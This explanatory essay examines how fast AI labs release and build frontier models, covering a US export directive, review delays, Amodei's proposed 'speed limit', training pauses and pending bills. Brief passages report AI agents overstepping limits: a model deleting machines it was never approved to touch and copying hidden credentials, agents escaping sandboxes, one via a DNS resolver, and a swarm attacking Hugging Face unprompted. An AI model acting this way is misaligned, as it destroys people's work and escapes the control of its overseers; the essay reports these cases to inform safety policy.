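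On 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes Anthropic's complaint that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic still switched the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

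On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added guardrails against the problem Amazon had found. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after customers had gone 19 days without it. Some customers complained that it now refused basic biology questions and passed routine coding work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.8 and other companies' models could have found the same vulnerability and written an exploit for it. If so, the hold did little to keep that ability from attackers, who could still use the other models.

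OpenAI instead released GPT-5.6 in two stages, to a limited group on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, 13 days later. Accounts differ on how voluntary the limited release was. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a preview that the government required, while R&D World describes a soft launch to OpenAI's own "trusted partners". Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, treats the staged release as a question of both safety testing and government involvement.

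The preview gave the four outside red-teaming firms a useful 13 extra days before general release, 36 instead of 23. Those 13 days were also part of the 77 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI's longest interval of the year up to then.

Neither hold seems to have slowed the companies' next models much. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, 45 days after Fable 5, close to its average interval between releases for the year. The directive could have harmed research more than sales, since it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Release dates show no sign of this harm, but they are too imprecise to rule out a few weeks of lost work.

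### Models already at work inside the lab

Testing a model before release comes too late to catch the risks of using it inside the lab. By the time OpenAI published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, its staff had used the model enough for the company to say it had significantly sped up development.

They had also seen it misbehave. In one case, a user had approved the deletion of three remote machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, the model copied login credentials from a hidden folder to a different machine to keep a job running. OpenAI caught both by monitoring internal traffic. Its simulations had predicted that the new model would do such things more often than GPT-5.5, and internal use showed an increase of similar size, though the rate was low in both cases.

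Some models never reach release testing. Anthropic has no plans to ship its internal Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of the model on 14 August from a company-wide risk report covering the period up to 15 July.

The main laws also deal mostly with release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. It also requires them to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, a period in which Anthropic has recently released about two models. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Neither law sets a minimum time for testing before release or before a lab's own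 researchers start using a model.

### A review that took 113 days

Reviews of a whole company can cover internal models, but they take longer. METR's review of the August report's section on automated research came out on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July cut-off for the models it covered.

In the meantime Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, Mythos 5.1 around the start of September and Opus 5.5 later that month. The models covered in the review were therefore at least three releases old when it came out, or four if Fable 5.1 counts separately from Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.2 followed four days later.

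Only part of the delay came from METR. Anthropic took 30 days to publish its report, and Opus 5 was already out by then. METR needed another 83 days, during which its team was also working on the much larger assessment of Anthropic's pace. Other reviews took almost as long:

| Section of Anthropic's risk report | Models covered | METR's review | Delay | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
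| Automated research, February | up to Opus 4.6 (5 February) | 8 May | 92 days | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 |
| Misalignment, August | as of 15 July | 20 October | 97 days | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| Automated research, August | as of 15 July | 5 November | 113 days | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 |

The delay for the February review counts from the release of Opus 4.6.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. It came out just 16 days before the review with far more access, so less thorough reviews may not save much time. Earlier access might save more, because a review that begins while a lab is still writing its own report doesn't have to wait for publication.

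An old review can still be useful if it finds a flaw in how a company tests or monitors its models, because the flaw probably affects the newer models too. METR's review of the February report led Anthropic to plan changes to the public version. But a finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability goes out of date as soon as a more capable model is in use.

### The case for smaller steps

Frequent releases also have a safety advantage. If each model is only slightly better than the last, testers know roughly what to expect and can reuse most of their work. For example, the replayed conversations predict the next model's behaviour best when people use it much as they used its predecessor.

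Public use then reveals problems that the tests missed. OpenAI starts with strict safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Amazon's researchers found the problem with Fable 5 within three days of its release. Weeks of use without a major incident made METR more confident that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR wouldn't have had that evidence if Anthropic had kept the model internal and released a much stronger one half a year later.

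Small improvements can add up before anyone finishes checking the first. Suppose a full review takes 16 weeks. One lab releases a model every 6 weeks, each 2 points better on some scale than the last, while a second lab releases one every 18 weeks, each 6 points better.

| | Small steps | Large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per release | 2 points | 6 points |
| Releases during the review | 2 | 0 |
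| Newest public model when the review ends | 4 points better than the reviewed one | the reviewed one |
| Newest public model in week 18 | 6 points better | 6 points better |

The first lab never finishes reviewing its newest model before a newer one replaces it, while the second lab's newest model is fully reviewed for two weeks out of every 18. But the first lab's users and testers never face a 6-point jump at once.

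Comparing each model only with the one before it makes the problem worse. If testers pass every model that is no more than 3 points better than the last, all of the first lab's models pass, however far they end up from the last fully reviewed model. Testers could prevent this by measuring each model's distance from that reviewed model and requiring a new review when the distance exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 3 points, the first lab would have to stop at its second new model, in week 12, and wait 4 weeks for the review.

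Public use also does not reveal faults that users cannot notice. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons failed to run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic made at least four main releases in those eleven months, and 133 million chats went through without the filters before it found the gap.

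## Anthropic's 14-day wait and the proposed legal speed limit

If testers can't keep up with new models, labs can build them more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to do this in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

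Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when a public letter called for a pause. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do show such behavior. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

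On 30 November Amodei outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

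The remaining principle is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Labs have for years used models for routine jobs such as filtering training data, and Amodei doesn't object to that. He wants to prevent a chain of models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a lab couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

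### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic has taken three steps of its own, which differ in what they stop:

| Step | What it stops | What can continue | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | capability research with a new model that advances the frontier | safety and security work with that model, all research with older ones | 14 days for each model |
| Pretraining delay | the start of pretraining for the next generation | other research | at least six weeks, from November to January |
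| Release pause | general release of new frontier models | use inside the company | until filters against misuse improve |

Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The wait could get longer over time, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

News coverage sometimes merged the last two steps. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week release delay, but the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) applies the six weeks to pretraining. Anthropic wants to use that time mainly to protect the next model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident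 had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

The release pause has no fixed end, so the seven-week average between main releases is a poor guide to when Anthropic's next model will come out. The pause doesn't by itself slow the company's research. The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's capability researchers from using a new model but doesn't delay its release, so customers could in principle use the model before those researchers do.

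Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The transfers, which include several of its most senior capability leads, could slow research more than the delayed training run does, but outsiders can't estimate by how much without knowing the size of the teams.

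### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already paused training twice. The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). Thousands of OpenAI's agents had hacked out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hundreds had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. OpenAI was testing an agent on a search task without internet access. The agent found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed the incident and said it was pausing training of its most advanced models. An employee added that the company had also stopped running its most capable models. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had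 tried again to break the system.

Accounts differ on when this pause began. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the start on 20 September, the day of the escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, from the announcement covered in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

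OpenAI therefore lost at most about 25 days of frontier training over the two pauses, compared with Anthropic's minimum of 42. But OpenAI interrupted work in progress, whereas Anthropic delayed a run it hadn't started and let other research continue. OpenAI also expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

### How a wait slows the loop

A waiting period has the largest effect if each model does all the work of building the next one. Suppose a lab needs 42 days to build a model. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 56 days, a third longer. If the lab later needs only 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle.

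| Wait | A 42-day cycle becomes | A 14-day cycle becomes | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 56 days | 28 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 102 days | 74 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 132 days | 104 days | 4 |

The last column assumes that building a model takes no time, so it is an upper limit. The wait sets a minimum length for each cycle, so growth can't become infinite by any fixed date, as Ord's argument showed. A fixed wait also slows a fast loop more than a slow one. Amodei compares it to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

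Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers keep working during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. At Anthropic's recent pace of 29 AECI points a year, a 14-day wait would leave them about 1 point behind, a 60-day wait about 5, and a 90-day wait about 7, which is nearly the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

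Even so, the total delay can grow longer than the wait. Take the earlier example of compounding progress, in which a lab starts at twice the old pace and doubles its pace each time it completes what used to be a year of progress. Suppose the pace rises only after a wait, during which the lab keeps working at its previous pace. The table shows how many months the lab needs to reach each level.

| Progress, in years at the old pace | No wait | Half-month wait | Two-month wait |
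|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.25 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 12 | 14 |

The first two-month wait sets the lab back one month, because the lab works for those two months at half the speed it otherwise could. The delay then grows, because the second model arrives late and must go through its own wait before it can help. By the fourth year's worth of progress, the lab is 2.75 months behind.

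### The modelled delays

The AI Futures Project has estimated these delays with its own model. Lifland gives median results for two milestones:

| Policy | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14-day wait throughout | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

Using the project's latest takeoff model, Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These results fit Lifland's, but they come from the same family of models, so they aren't independent confirmation. That family also failed to predict the acceleration that METR found in 2026.

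Lifland calls his assumptions about the legal wait generous. He assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. A law couldn't take effect that soon, and Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The true delay would probably be shorter, unless the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

The AI Futures Project's dates for full automation span more than a year, so nobody could tell from the arrival date alone whether a 60-day wait had worked.

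Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months. Lifland also recommends a period longer than 90 days, but he welcomes Anthropic's 14-day wait, partly because it gives the company practice with this kind of limit.

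### The small effect of the pretraining delay

In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the true figure is probably far below six weeks because Anthropic keeps doing research during the delay.

A delayed run can use what the researchers found during the delay. Epoch AI's estimates of progress in chips and algorithms imply that six weeks of progress makes training about 1.17 times as efficient. A run that would have taken 100 days can then reach the same effective compute in 85, which recovers 15 of the 42 lost days. If algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, as they may be doing now at Anthropic, the run takes about 70 days and recovers 30.

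When a base model is late, researchers can still get better models by post-training the bases they already have, and they can use the chips reserved for pretraining to run experiments. They lose only the extra help that the new base would have given for a few weeks. This delay happens once, whereas a waiting period affects every model in the chain.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true of a company's market position, and it doesn't conflict with Lifland's result, because a lab can lose six weeks to a competitor while dangerous AI still arrives at almost the same time.

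### Limits on compute and on danger

An AI R&D compute cap would let a lab keep its newest models but limit the chips it may use for capability research. By Greenblatt's rule, a lab that lost half of its research compute would make software progress at 73% of its previous rate. If AI had made software progress 2.5 times as fast, the cap would have to cut research compute by 87% to cancel the speedup.

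Unlike a waiting period, a cap slows research from the first day and works even if a lab improves one model continuously, with no clear point at which a new one begins. However, a fixed cap doesn't stop acceleration. Under the same rule, doubling AI uplift with research compute held constant still makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast. Better algorithms can also get more out of each experiment, so the government would probably have to tighten the cap over time.

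Amodei is open to compute caps but, according to Johnson, prefers safety thresholds that block models without suitable safeguards, because these reward companies for building safer technology. A lab could go ahead once it solved its security problems, whereas a compute cap would slow all labs, however careful. He suggests that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

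The AI Futures Project prefers caps. Lifland doubts that regulators can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. METR's failure to get a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol supports him, because a threshold is only useful if the test behind it is reliable. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks in the public interest.

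In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes these limits as evolving. They would restrict how capable AI becomes but not how fast labs reach the limit.

### Brinton's rule

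Jacob Brinton proposes that labs use only publicly released models for research. At first this would work much like a 60-day wait, since the average gap he measured between Anthropic's internal and public models equals about two months of progress.

The lab could then shorten the delay by releasing models sooner. The public would get better models earlier, and users would find more of the models' faults. But the rule would also reward a lab for hurrying its safety tests.

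Combined with Anthropic's current release pause, the rule would be much stricter than 60 days. Researchers would have to keep working with Fable 5.2 or another released model until the misuse filters were good enough, however long that took. This would give Anthropic a strong reason to fix the filters, but it would also hold back research over a danger that has little to do with research. A model that helps strangers make weapons may be fairly safe in the hands of the lab's own researchers. The rule would be most useful against a lab that quietly relies on models nobody outside has examined.

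### The case for a full pause

Lifland would go much further than a waiting period and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The United States would use the pause to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, US labs would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with AI doing some of the research. If Lifland is right, no US lead over China is long enough, and only an international agreement could provide the time.

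Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that companies can build it safely without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones.

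A lab that fears disaster can still have a reason not to stop alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads it and 60% if another company does. If only Anthropic stops, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. The argument depends entirely on those two numbers, and a company is a poor judge of how much safer it is than its rivals. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a law that stops everyone.

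### Checking that a lab complies

Outsiders know when a lab releases a model, but not when it finishes training the model or what its staff use it for. One of the first comments on Anthropic's pretraining delay raised this problem, asking whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that if the delay were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

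A legal waiting period would need precise definitions. If the wait starts when training ends, a lab might use an unfinished version of the model while training continues. If the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a lab could improve its model in small steps that never trigger it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed a wait.

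The exception for safety work is sensible, because a lab has to study its new model to make it safer. But some of that work, such as writing a tool that speeds up alignment experiments, might also speed up capability experiments. If staff write the tool with the new model on day 3 and the capability team copies it on day 4, the wait loses some of its effect.

Evaluators inside the lab could check most of this, given access to usage records and training logs. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have such a role at Anthropic. METR's experience in the autumn suggests that voluntary access may not be enough, because Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. A regulator would need that figure to enforce a compute cap.

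### Bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They include Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

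The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a speed limit because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed into law in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to have automated AI research.

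None of the three would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view that federal law should mainly set a minimum. He also argues that complying with federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Amodei also backs three export-control bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as part of his answer to the objection that slowing down helps China.

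### China and the opponents of slowing

Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a 60- to 90-day wait that delayed US labs by 3.5 to 5 months would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about a month. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the whole lead, so he needs export controls to slow China, or an agreement with it. His September plan included coordination with China, but Lifland complains that the November essay hardly mentions it.

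President Trump has rejected a slowdown for the same reason. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, he told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead, as Condon reports. At the meeting with Xi, he agreed to share information with China about AI dangers. Any of the bills would need his signature, unless two thirds of each house voted to override a veto.

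The industry is divided too. Parekh recalls that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A company can easily endorse a slowdown before it has to give anything up. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest gains in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

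Others suspect Anthropic's motives. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that in June the company called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before the call, at a valuation near $1 trillion. That timing doesn't prove anything about the company's reasons. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, so investors evidently didn't think the delays would cost it much.

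Slowing down also has a downside that doesn't depend on competition. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, a four-month delay means four more months of deaths that AI could have prevented. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes later AI models, which neither Lifland's model nor Gould and Bostock's model estimates.
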